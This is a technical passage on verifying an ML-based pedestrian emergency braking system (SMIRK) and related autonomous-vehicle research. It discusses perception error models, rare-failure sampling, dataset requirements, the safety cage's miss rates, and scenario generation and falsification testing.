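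Suppose the contract for the stopped-vehicle scenario is that the reported gap never exceeds the true gap by more than 2 metres. A car that plans to stop 4 metres behind the stopped vehicle would then stop at least 2 metres behind it, as long as its brakes can follow the plan. Engineers could prove this from the equations of motion. The proof would hold even if errors in different frames were dependent, because it would cover every sequence of permitted errors.

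It is uncertain whether the software will satisfy the contract. A single missed vehicle would violate the contract above, so engineers would have to write it for the output of the tracker, which can bridge eight misses in a row. They also cannot prove that a neural network complies. Researchers have built contracts from data for camera-based lane keeping and for automated aircraft landing, the subject of *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), but they check compliance only on recorded examples. The software can still violate the contract when it encounters an unusual car that is absent from the recordings.

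Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, object that such assumptions may fail when a system moves to a new environment. They replace the fixed error limit with ranges of probabilities:

1. Divide the possible situations into cells and use recorded runs to estimate, for each cell, a range for the probability of each perception result.
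2. Calculate the highest probability of failure that any values within these ranges would allow.
3. Use recordings from the new environment to calculate how likely it is that its own probabilities lie within the ranges.

The result might be a 95% probability that at least 99% of runs in the new environment are safe. If the new environment differs too much, that probability falls, and the team can see that its proof no longer applies. Peper and colleagues have tried this on a synthetic navigation task and on "mountain car", a standard toy problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Their model redraws the environment's random influences at every time step, but an odd paint finish stays the same throughout an approach, so engineers would have to include it in the description of the situation. Otherwise the model would treat the resulting misses as independent.

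### Sampling rare failures from an error model

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) estimates crash probability by simulation. The researchers had to solve two problems: simulated images don't look like real ones, and a good detector fails so rarely that few simulations end in a crash.

A perception error model replaces the detector, so the simulator needs to supply only facts about the scene, not images. The model is a small neural network that takes facts such as a vehicle's position and how much of it is hidden, and outputs the probability that the real detector would find it. It was trained on the results of a YOLOv3 detector for 37,498 labelled objects in real KITTI photographs.

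Importance sampling estimates the probability of rare crashes by making missed detections more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose the real miss rate is 1% and the simulation uses 50%. Each miss then multiplies the run's weight by 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and each detection multiplies it by 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. The estimated crash probability is the total weight of the runs that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of runs. Without such a method, estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within about 1% would take 10 billion runs.

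The difficulty is choosing how much to raise the miss rate, and where. Their algorithm learns this from the simulations:

1. Train the error model, and make a second model, the sampling model, that starts with similar miss rates.
2. Run 100 simulations with the sampling model, and rank them by how close the car came to a crash.
3. Select the most dangerous few per cent and retrain the sampling model to make such runs more common. Runs that are more probable under the error model count for more, but the algorithm softens these weights so that a few runs do not dominate.
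4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for ten rounds in total. The selection becomes stricter until it contains only crashes.
5. Run 100 final simulations and calculate the weighted estimate.

Innes and Ramamoorthy tested the algorithm in CARLA, an open driving simulator. In the test, one car follows 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h until the leading car brakes abruptly. The rear car brakes hard if it detects an obstacle within 10 metres, and a gap of less than 2 metres counts as a crash.

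| Miss rates in the simulation | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the error model | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% at every distance | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 50% at every distance | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned by the algorithm | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The constant rate of 50% caused the most crashes, but those crashes were extremely improbable and involved many more misses than a crash requires. The algorithm learned to leave the detector almost unchanged at long range and to add misses only when the cars were close. Its estimate has a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, so it gives at best the order of magnitude. The estimate can't be checked against a true value because ordinary simulation would take far too long to produce one.

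The simulation gives a crash probability as low as 5 in 10¹⁵ because it draws each miss independently, given the facts about the scene. This estimate is therefore not good evidence that the real car is safe. If a lasting fault disabled the detector throughout just one braking event in a billion, and the car crashed each time, the true probability would be 200,000 times the estimate.

Such causes are plausible. The error model scored 0.78 at telling the detector's misses from its successes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so its inputs leave much unexplained. Some of the missing information, such as a vehicle's colour, does not change between frames. Innes and Ramamoorthy doubt that the KITTI labels are sufficient, since weather, time of day and reflections also affect detection. They assume that the model's probabilities are accurate and that perception is the only source of randomness.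 The model also leaves out false positives, so the method cannot estimate the risk of ghost braking.

One remedy would be to sample lasting causes, such as rain or unusual paint, once per run, then sample misses frame by frame with those causes fixed. A written calculation can do the same using ISCaP's perception conditions. In both cases, engineers can include only the causes they have thought of and measured. For other causes, they must use the much weaker limit from Vaicenavicius and colleagues or keep an allowance in the risk budget.

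All these methods also require a point in the system where engineers can compare what the software perceives with what is really there, which end-to-end driving systems may lack. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis supervised by Czarnecki, argues that existing safety assessments do not capture how bad weather or a faulty sensor affects the decisions of end-to-end systems. It proposes a framework for predicting the resulting risk.

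## Specifying the data and testing the trained detector

A miss rate applies only to pedestrians and conditions like those in the test images, so AMLAS requires engineers to specify what the images must contain. Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements for SMIRK under four headings, which they took from a 2021 paper by Ashmore and colleagues. Relevant data show the intended operating context, complete data cover all of it, balanced data represent each group fairly, and accurate data have correct labels. The table traces one example under each heading.

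| Heading | Starting point | Data requirement | What the team generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The ODD allows at most one pedestrian | An image with a pedestrian contains exactly one | One figure per run |
| Complete | Pedestrians in the ODD stand still or move at less than 15 km/h | Paces from standing still to 15 km/h | Figures moving at 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s (up to 14.4 km/h) |
| Balanced | The detector must find pedestrians whatever their size or appearance | Fair representation by gender and age | Four men, three women and one boy |
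| Accurate | A detection counts only if its box matches the label | The labelled box contains the whole person and is at most 10% larger than the smallest such box | Boxes that a script drew from the simulator's pixel labels |

The data are incomplete because they include nobody standing still. The slowest figure walks at 1 m/s, but SMIRK must also brake for a person standing on the road, which Borg and colleagues describe as a difficult case for some pedestrian detection systems. The team took the variety of box shapes as evidence that the data cover the required paces. That variety suggests that the figures walk and run, but not that any stand. Some whole-system tests include standing pedestrians, but the detector's published miss rates do not cover them.

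Other requirements are too loose for a dataset to fail. For example, the data must contain "both positive and negative examples", meaning pedestrians and things that are not pedestrians, but a single picture of a cone would be enough to meet the negative half. The team was stricter about distance and required data covering the full range from 10 to 100 metres.

### Generating the images

Eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue each perform the same 616 runs, for a total of 4,928 pedestrian runs. In 560 of the 616, the figure crosses the road from the left or right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances (2 × 4 × 7 × 10). In the other 56, it moves along the road, towards the car or away from it, at one of four speeds and seven sideways positions (2 × 4 × 7). Five basic shapes (a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder) also cross the road at 4 m/s, from either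 side and at ten distances, which adds 100 runs.

The car stands still while recording 10 images per second. Between the first and fifth of five successive images, a car travelling at 70 km/h would come about 8 metres closer, but the fastest figure moves only 1.6 metres. Successive images are therefore more alike than they would be in a real approach, and results on consecutive misses may not apply to a moving car.

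The simulated scenes contain only what someone scripts, so the detector sees very few objects other than pedestrians. About 2% of the development images contain no pedestrian, and nearly all of those show an empty road. The rest, 0.23% of the total, show a cylinder. Borg and colleagues found these cylinder images essential for teaching the detector to tell people from shapes, and they consider how to specify negative examples for simulated data an open question. Extending the ODD would also require new data. For example, a team that wanted SMIRK to handle groups would need sequences in which several pedestrians cross. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* includes 104 additional sequences of this kind.

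### Keeping whole figures out of training

Successive images from one run are nearly identical, so splitting the images at random would put near-copies of the training images into the test data. SMIRK's developers instead assigned each figure and shape to only one of the three datasets.

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
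| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The split makes the verification test harder and more informative, because the detector has to find people who were not in its training data. Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company that took no part in developing the detector, led the verification.

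It also weakens the claim that the data are balanced. The eight human figures are 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children. The team chose these shares to resemble pedestrian deaths in Sweden (57%, 31% and 12%) while including more women for fairness. But the shares are for all three datasets combined, and the training dataset contains only two men, one woman and no children. A balance requirement should specify which dataset it applies to.

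### Results by slice

The verification data contain 208,884 images. The testers also scored slices, which are subsets that share a property such as distance, to find weaknesses that do not show up in the average. The table gives misses divided by the total of misses and correct detections, calculated from the published counts.

| Slice | Detections plus misses | Missed by detector alone | Missed with safety cage |
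|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 86,856 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Cut off by the image edge | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Running | 56,846 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Woman | 67,569 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Boy | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

Without the cage, the detector missed a pedestrian within 50 metres in 165 images, and a pedestrian cut off by the edge of the image in 165 images. A pedestrian has to be close to the car to be cut off, so these are almost certainly the same images. If so, the detector on its own drew a box in every image of a fully visible pedestrian within 50 metres.

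The boy's high miss rate comes almost entirely from images taken at long range, where he covers very few pixels. Beyond 80 metres, the detector missed him in 24% of images but missed the two adults in only about ten images combined. This matters little at SMIRK's top speed, because SMIRK then uses the camera only within 80 metres of a standing person. At 90 km/h, the same weakness would delay SMIRK's response to children.

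### How the safety cage decides

The safety cage is an out-of-distribution detector, which means that it looks for input unlike the training data. Its autoencoder compresses the patch of image around a detection by about 97%, to 1,024 numbers, and then rebuilds it. The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the original values xᵢ and the rebuilt values yᵢ:

error = ((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²) ÷ n

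SMIRK rejects the detection if the error exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that corresponds to a typical difference of about 6% of the brightness range. The team chose this threshold so that it would reject about as many validation samples as there were outliers, all of which were cylinders.

At first the autoencoder examined the whole image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone took up too little of the image to change the error noticeably. The team then tried three ways of cropping the image and got the best results by stretching the contents of the detector's box to the proportions of an average pedestrian. The cage can now reject a cone, but it has largely lost the ability to detect weather conditions.

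The 10-metre limit below which SMIRK skips the autoencoder was another compromise. Borg and colleagues attribute the poor results at close range to a shortage of close-up training images. They compared limits of 10, 20 and 30 metres. The autoencoder separated cylinders from people much better with the limit at 30, but they chose 10 to keep the cage active more of the time.

### What the cage cost, and who paid

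Within 80 metres, the cage cut false positives from 0.21% to 0.015% per image, which brought SMIRK under its limit of 0.1%. Within 50 metres, it raised the reported miss rate from 0.18% to 3.2%, still under the limit of 7%.

The first of these figures makes the detector look much better at rejecting shapes than it is, because more than 99% of the verification images come from pedestrian runs. Those runs account for 207,884 images, and the runs with cubes and pyramids account for 1,000. Subtracting the false positives in the pedestrian runs from the total leaves 456 in the other 1,000 images, so the detector alone mistook a shape, usually a pyramid, for a person in nearly half of them. The cage rejected every shape, so SMIRK needs either the cage or a detector trained on more kinds of object.

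In exchange, the cage rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, all within 50 metres.

| Figure | Misses without cage | Misses with cage | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Woman | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the increase. If he appears in a third of the pedestrian images within 50 metres (about 29,000 images), SMIRK missed him in roughly 9% of them. The miss rate is about 8% with the team's denominator, which includes images without pedestrians. Both figures are above the 7% limit.

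Borg and colleagues checked the limits for children, the group they considered most troublesome and the one with the most misses over all distances. They reported a miss rate of 0.81% for children within 50 metres. The limit applies only within 50 metres, so they should have checked the group with the most misses in that range.

Clothing is the likely cause. The team trained the autoencoder on people in casual and business clothes, and the woman and the boy both wear similar clothes. The two figures in the internal test also wore familiar styles, and the cage added only 20 misses within 50 metres, so that test did not reveal the problem. If the team had included the worker in the training data, the verification test would probably not have revealed it either.

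The effect on the road could be worse than 9%, since SMIRK never rechecks an object that the cage has rejected. It would also affect people who work on the road. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, made a similar complaint about production cars that hit dummies in reflective clothing, calling it "untenable" that safety clothing may make people harder to recognise. The cause in those cars is unknown and may be different.

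Adding images of the worker to the training data would probably fix the detector's error on him, but his images could no longer serve as an independent test. The team would need other workers in other clothes, but the simulator's catalogue has only male workers.

### Two checks on the reported figures

A reviewer should recalculate the "TP rate" (true positive rate), which the team uses to check the requirement for 93% accuracy within 80 metres. With the cage, the reported figure is

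149,214 correct detections ÷ 158,066 images = 94.4%

The denominator includes images with no pedestrian, where a correct detection is impossible. A perfect detector would score only about 96%. Recall divides by correct detections plus misses instead:

149,214 ÷ (149,214 + 2,972) = 98.0%

The unusual denominator makes SMIRK look worse than it is in this case, but better in the miss rate. The reported miss rate of 3.2% within 50 metres is 2,927 misses divided by 92,592 images, and leaving out images without a pedestrian raises it to 3.4%. The difference is small, but a team could halve its miss rate by doubling its test set with pictures of empty road. The reported rate of 99.4% for children within 80 metres leaves such images out, so it is comparable with 98.0%, not 94.4%.

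The other check concerns the conflicting limits on runs of misses, 1% in the requirement and 3% in the test. The journal version of the safety case still contains both, and RISE's README for the code repository mentions neither. The detector alone would meet both limits, with two or more misses in 0.13% of five-image sequences. Adding the cage raises the figure to 2.3%, so SMIRK meets the 3% limit but fails the 1% limit.

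The same result is evidence that misses are not independent. With the cage, SMIRK missed 2.0% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of sequences would have contained two or more. The observed share was six times as high, so the misses cluster on particular people, in time, or both.

### Pedestrians on real streets

SMIRK's slices are simple because it has a simple operating environment. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. The dataset marks 17 joints on each body and records whether each joint is visible. The researchers used the joints to classify posture automatically, for example by whether a knee was bent more than 12 degrees, then compared miss rates between groups.

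The detectors were biased against people with their legs together, with straight arms, or seen from the side. People seen from the side are often crossing the road, so this bias affects those most at risk. SMIRK's data cover side views well, since 91% of the runs are crossings, but they are weaker on legs held together, which the researchers take as a sign of standing still.

Hidden legs caused more misses than a hidden head or upper body. The best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 5.6% of pedestrians overall at a confidence threshold of 0.25. Its miss rate was 6.4 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden, but only about 2 points higher when the left eye was. For a weaker detector, ALFNet, a hidden left ankle added almost 29 points to the miss rate. On a city street, a parked car can easily hide a pedestrian's legs. The average joint was hidden in 39% of the pedestrians in this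 dataset. SMIRK's scenes contain no objects that could hide a pedestrian, and the edge of the image cuts off only 0.5% of the pedestrians in its verification data.

These comparisons also depend on the confidence threshold. ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians when the researchers accepted every box and 61% at a threshold of 0.75. A team should therefore compare groups at the threshold the car will use.

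Khoshkdahan and colleagues summarise earlier studies that found differences between demographic groups. In one, detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. Others found slightly more misses for women, lower precision for people with darker skin in low light, and stronger biases at night. SMIRK's figures allow comparisons only by gender and age. The verification data include just one boy and one woman, so any difference could come from the particular figure rather than from gender or age.

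### Light and weather

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST tied detection to stopping distance. A simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 mph while five detectors processed the camera images. To pass, the detectors' average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car was about 26 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on dry asphalt, and stay at or above that level. The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios.

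Fog and a low sun reduced detection the most, and their effect was greater at longer distances and when the sign was partly hidden. Limited tests with a real vehicle also showed worse detection in difficult conditions. Stop signs are flat, red and standardised, so the results cannot be used to estimate a miss rate for pedestrians, but they suggest which conditions, and which combinations of them, a pedestrian dataset should sample most densely. The test was also lenient in the rain because the researchers used the dry stopping distance in every scenario, although by their formula a car on a wet road could need about 51 metres to stop.

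SMIRK's ODD excludes fog, low sun and darkness, so its good results say nothing about any of them.

### Would the cage work on a real road?

Pavlitska and colleagues recommend out-of-distribution detection to address the risk that a network fails on an object it has never seen, a risk they rate as high. They do not test such a detector, so their analysis supports trying the method but not relying on it. SMIRK's cage rejected every shape in its tests, but those were plain geometric objects on an almost unchanging background. The objects and people on real roads vary far more.

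Better training data can reduce the problem but may not remove it, because the cage measures how unfamiliar an object looks, while the braking decision depends on whether it is a person. Someone in unusual clothes is unfamiliar but still a person, and a shop-window dummy may look familiar enough for the cage to accept it. A road test would therefore have to measure separately how often the cage accepts objects that are not people and how often it rejects people, broken down by clothing and distance.

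Measuring the second rate requires many different people. To show with 95% confidence that the cage wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of road workers, a team would need to test a random sample of 299 workers with no rejections, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Thousands of images of one worker could not replace this sample, because the cage might treat that worker the same way in nearly all of them.

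Designers could also make a wrong rejection less harmful by having the car warn the driver or brake gently, instead of cancelling braking altogether as SMIRK does. This would still give an unfamiliar pedestrian some protection, but it would also cause some unnecessary warnings and mild braking.

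## Generating test scenarios and testing the whole braking system

Tests on stored images cannot show whether a car stops in time, because the detector's output doesn't affect the next image. In a whole-system test, the radar, camera software, safety cage and brakes work together in a moving car, and each braking decision changes what the sensors record next. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, point out that such closed-loop systems tolerate some errors, so an image that causes a network to make a mistake may not make the car behave incorrectly. Conversely, in two of SMIRK's tests, the car hit the pedestrian even though the detector found them at the first opportunity.

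### From a sentence to a runnable test

Engineers usually reach a runnable test in three steps. They describe a course of events in words (a functional scenario), replace the words with parameters and ranges (a logical scenario), and choose one value for each parameter (a concrete scenario). *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) applies these steps to an automated valet parking system at the supplier DENSO. The table compares an example from that paper with one from SMIRK. The concrete values for valet parking are only illustrative.

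| Level | Valet parking | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Two pedestrians walk out from between parked cars. The nearer one hides the other, who steps into the car's path. | A pedestrian is on a collision course with a car on a country road. |
| Logical | Car's speed from −1 to 2.8 m/s; one-way lane at least 3 m wide | Car's speed up to 20 m/s; pedestrian's speed from 0 to 3 m/s; three ranges of distance |
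| Concrete | Car at 2.5 m/s in a 3 m lane; pedestrian steps out 4 m ahead | Car at 16 m/s; pedestrian starts 20 m ahead and runs towards it at 3 m/s |

Most of the ranges come from the ODD. The valet parking system's safety goal is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian unless it is standing still, so every test has a clear pass or fail result. This goal is realistic in a car park because the system must brake at 7 m/s² or more in an emergency, which stops a car travelling at 2.8 m/s within 0.56 metres. On a country road, some collisions are unavoidable by the time a pedestrian appears, so deciding what counts as a pass needs more thought.

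Varying the parameters cannot make up for a missing functional scenario. For instance, none of SMIRK's scenarios has a pedestrian who turns back halfway across the road. Choosing functional scenarios by crash frequency also leaves out rare but severe crashes.

### Grids and combinations

The simplest way to generate concrete scenarios is to divide each parameter into a few classes and combine them. Borg and colleagues used six factors for pedestrians.

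| Factor | Classes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Left of the road, centre, right | 3 |
| Distance from the car | Under 25 m, 25 to 50 m, over 50 m | 3 |
| Appearance | Six figures from the simulator's catalogue | 6 |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0, 1 or 3 m/s | 3 |
| Direction | Five angles, from straight towards the car to straight away | 5 |
| Car's speed | Under 10 m/s, 10 to 15 m/s, 15 to 20 m/s | 3 |

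These give 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 2,430 combinations. For objects that should not trigger braking, the team used four basic shapes and left out direction, which gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations.

Pairwise testing reduces these numbers. It requires every class of one factor to appear at least once with every class of each other factor, but not every combination of three or more. A single test with six factors covers 15 pairs, so a small set of tests can cover many pairs. The method is good at finding failures that depend on two conditions, such as a small figure at long range, but can easily miss those that depend on three. An open-source tool reduced SMIRK's combinations to 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, although 25 scenarios cannot include all 30 pairings of six appearances with five directions.

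For each scenario, the team chose an exact distance and car speed that would cause a collision if SMIRK did not brake. They then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in every numerical value, for a total of 76 runs. Euro NCAP's 2026 tests also vary key parameters to check that a car's performance is robust.

Borg and colleagues consider a systematic grid a necessary starting point for a safety argument and automated search a useful addition for finding weaknesses. This division is sensible because an assessor can read a grid, repeat it and see what it leaves out, whereas a search concentrates its tests wherever the system seems weakest.

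### What happened in SMIRK's tests

SMIRK never braked for a shape. It took at most 51.6 milliseconds to process an image, about half the time allowed. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, it started braking in the first frame in which the radar reported a time to collision below 4 seconds. In 23 of them, the car stopped or slowed enough to avoid the pedestrian, in one case by only 1 metre.

These results are weaker evidence about the safety cage than they appear. Every shape had the same simple radar signature, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed the outcome. Each human figure also appeared in only four or five scenarios. With the cage, SMIRK missed the construction worker in roughly 9% of close-range verification images. If it failed at that rate per encounter, it would still have a 69% chance (0.91⁴) of succeeding in all of four runs, and a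 47% chance in all of eight, counting the randomised repeats.

Two scenarios ended in a collision. In TC-OS-5, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit them at 15.99 m/s (58 km/h). In TC-OS-9, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.11 m/s before the impact. Borg and colleagues attribute both collisions to the short starting distance, but some arithmetic shows that this explanation is incomplete.

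Suppose the car brakes at 7 m/s² from the start of TC-OS-5. After t seconds, the gap to the runner is

gap = 20 − (16 + 3) × t + ½ × 7 × t²

The distance reaches zero after 1.43 seconds, when the car has slowed to 16 − 7 × 1.43 = 6 m/s. The short distance therefore explains the collision, but not why the car had lost only 0.01 m/s, which takes just over a thousandth of a second of braking at 7 m/s².

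In TC-OS-9, the car should have stopped in 11² ÷ 14 = 8.6 metres, well short of the pedestrian. The next table shows how a delay before full braking would change both outcomes, assuming the second pedestrian walks diagonally towards the car at 1 m/s, as planned.

| Delay before full braking | Impact speed in TC-OS-5 | Impact speed in TC-OS-9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 m/s | No collision |
| 0.5 s | 11.6 m/s | 2.3 m/s |
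| 1.0 s | 15.6 m/s | 8.8 m/s |
| Reported by Borg and colleagues | 15.99 m/s | 3.11 m/s |

A delay of about 0.53 seconds would explain TC-OS-9, but TC-OS-5 would need a delay of about 1.05 seconds, which is the entire time before the impact. Weaker brakes do not explain both results either. A deceleration of 4.1 m/s² would fit TC-OS-9, but it would still have slowed the car to about 11 m/s in TC-OS-5.

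The reported delay of zero does not rule out a late response. The delay runs from the radar's first report of a TTC below 4 seconds to the braking command, so it stays at zero if the radar reports late or the brakes are slow to act on the command. The simulator may also have recorded the speed at the wrong moment. The team logged the distance at which the radar first reported the danger, which would narrow down the cause. In TC-OS-5, a distance close to 20 metres would mean that the brakes or the recorded speed are at fault, while a distance close to zero would mean that the radar is at fault.

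TC-OS-9 also has inconsistent published values. According to the test plan, the pedestrian starts 5 metres to the right of the centre of the road and walks at 1 m/s. They would still be more than 3 metres from the centre when a steadily braking car arrived, so there should have been no contact. The plan also puts the car in the speed class below 10 m/s, while the results give 11 m/s. Someone would have to rerun the scenario from SMIRK's repository to find out which values are wrong.

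### When the detector is right and the car still hits someone

SMIRK passed both scenarios because the test's criterion is that it "commences" emergency braking. The randomised repeats all passed too, but a pass does not rule out a collision. In the run with a margin of 1 metre, the car started at 15 m/s. A 10% higher speed adds about 3.4 metres to the stopping distance, so a randomised version could have hit the pedestrian and still passed.

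The starting distance and the speeds of the car and the runner caused the collision in TC-OS-5, and no improvement to the detector would have prevented it. The detector recognised the runner in the first image it received and could have comfortably met every limit on misses, position errors and processing time. With braking at 7 m/s² from the first moment, the car could have avoided the runner only at speeds up to 14 m/s (50 km/h). To protect the runner, engineers would have to lower the car's speed, make the car react to people before they are on a collision course, or give it another way to avoid them, such as steering.

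A better criterion would use the same arithmetic. Any contact would be a failure if the car can physically avoid the pedestrian; otherwise, the impact speed should be close to the lowest achievable, which is 6 m/s in TC-OS-5. SMIRK's system requirement already supports this approach, since its rationale is that the car should reduce its speed when a collision is inevitable. SMIRK would have failed both scenarios under this criterion, and the team would have had to find out why.

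### Searching for failures

Grid testing runs as many tests in easy conditions as in hard ones, while search uses the result of each simulation to choose the next. Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, applied search to an emergency braking system designed much like SMIRK.

Their scenarios have nine variables. Four describe the surroundings (precipitation, fog, visibility and the shape of the road), and five describe the speeds of the car and pedestrian and the pedestrian's position and direction. The four variables for the surroundings have 11,242 combinations. Simulating each combination once, with the other five variables fixed, would take more than nine days at an average of 1.2 minutes per simulation.

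The algorithm combines evolutionary search, which repeatedly selects and modifies the most promising scenarios, with a decision tree, which sorts scenarios by a series of simple conditions:

1. Generate 100 varied scenarios and simulate them.
2. Score each one on the detector's certainty, the speed of any impact, and how close the pedestrian comes to the car's field of view.
3. Select scenarios that do well on these scores, mix their values, change some at random, and simulate the results. Do this for five generations.
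4. Label every scenario so far as a failure or not, and build a decision tree that separates the two groups.
5. Find the branches in which most scenarios are failures, and repeat steps 3 and 4 inside those regions until 24 hours have passed.

One early tree shows how the regions form. Of 1,200 scenarios, 21% were failures. The failure rate was 41% on curves with a radius of 10 to 40 metres, and 69% when the pedestrian on those curves also moved at 7.2 km/h or more and within a certain range of directions.

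Over 15 runs, the algorithm found 731 distinct failures, compared with 411 for the same evolutionary search without decision trees. The regions also narrowed from an average of 17.2% of the search space to 3.5%. The regions may be more useful to an engineer than the individual failures. They suggested that a camera with a wider field of view, or a second camera, would help on curves, where pedestrians come into view late.

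The search also exposed a fault in the test set-up. The researchers were surprised that curves did not at first appear among the dangerous regions. They traced this to an error in calculating the time to collision, which had labelled some collisions as harmless.

The definition of failure determines what such a search can find. Here, a failure means that the system detects the pedestrian with a certainty above 0.5 and the car still hits them at more than 30 km/h. SMIRK's TC-OS-5 is the same kind of event. Cases where the detector misses the pedestrian do not count as failures, and the search avoids them because it favours high certainty. Finding missed pedestrians would require a separate search that rewards low certainty.

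Long simulations limit how many scenarios a search can test. One remedy is a surrogate, a fast model that learns to predict the simulator's result, so that the search runs the full simulation only for promising scenarios. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) examines this approach on a valet parking system, in a scenario where a pillar or parked vehicle hides a pedestrian. Another remedy is to skip the images and give the braking software the positions of objects directly. Singh, Hari and colleagues, in *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate that this can make simulation 100 to 1,000 times faster. Engineers then have to use a perception error model to add the detector's errors.

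### Searching against a formal requirement

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues wrote their scores by hand for one system, whereas formal falsification derives the score from the requirement. Engineers write the requirement in a precise language, such as signal temporal logic, which can express conditions about time. A program then calculates the robustness of each run, a number that is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run violates it. The search looks for the run with the lowest robustness.

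For the requirement that the car never touches the pedestrian, the robustness is simply the smallest gap during the run:

ρ = minimum over all times t of gap(t)

SMIRK's run with a margin of 1 metre has a robustness of 1, which makes it a much better starting point for a search than one with a margin of 30 metres. Requirements with deadlines work in a similar way. Tuncali and colleagues give the example that the perception system should classify a road user correctly within one second of the lidar being able to see them. For a camera system with SMIRK's confidence threshold of 0.448, a comparable score would be

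ρ = minimum over all times t when a person becomes visible of (highest confidence from t to t + 1 s) − 0.448

If a person's highest confidence in that second is 0.60, the margin is 0.152. The search would then change the scenario to reduce it.

Tuncali and colleagues, at Arizona State University and Toyota, built a tool called Sim-ATAV that generates test scenarios and runs the perception software inside the simulation. It uses covering arrays, a general form of pairwise testing, for discrete parameters such as vehicle model, and searches over continuous ones such as speed. Engineers can write requirements for both the sensors and the whole car, then search for runs that violate both. This finds sensor failures that lead to a collision and filters out the many that do not.

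Scenic is a programming language from the University of California, Berkeley, for describing scenes. An engineer might specify a parked van on the right and a pedestrian 1 to 3 metres behind it, facing the road, and Scenic generates random scenes that meet these conditions. VerifAI, also from Berkeley, runs such scenes in a simulator, checks each run against a formal requirement, and can use the results to choose the next scene. For SMIRK, a Scenic program could describe the whole ODD in a form that both an assessor and a simulator can read.

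Falsification suits teams that already have precise requirements and want counterexamples to them. Finding none does not prove that none exist, since the search may have stopped too early or in the wrong place.

### Traffic that learns to cause a crash

The pedestrians in SMIRK's scenarios move at a constant speed in a constant direction, so a few numbers fully describe their movement. An adversarial road user instead reacts to the car in ways intended to make it fail. Engineers can train one by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A pedestrian trained against SMIRK might observe the car's speed and distance every tenth of a second, choose a pace and direction, and receive a reward that rises with the impact speed.

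Without other constraints, this pedestrian would probably learn to wait beside the road and jump out when the car was 5 metres away. That would reveal little about SMIRK, because no car could stop in time. The reward therefore has to penalise movements that real people rarely make, and the choice of penalty largely determines which crashes turn up in training.

Even a simple model can allow an impossible manoeuvre. Tuncali and colleagues explain their notation with a toy example in which a car with adaptive cruise control follows an adversarial car. The adversary sets its own acceleration and driving mode, normal or sport, at about 200 points in time, and the car behind runs into it. But sport mode doubles the car's speed in the equations, so switching back to normal halves it instantly, which no real driver could do.

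Learned adversaries are most useful where several road users respond to each other, as at a busy junction. They would add little to SMIRK's current tests. If a team wanted to extend the ODD to less predictable pedestrians, though, they could help it find which changes of pace or direction the braking logic handles worst.

### Recorded drives and generated scenes

Engineers can use recorded driving to create test scenarios by reproducing an event as it happened or by generating new events that follow the statistics of the recordings. Han, Karbowski and colleagues (2025) observe in *Processing and Analyzing Real-World Driving Data* that generation can produce a wider range of scenarios, including dangerous ones that are rare in the data.

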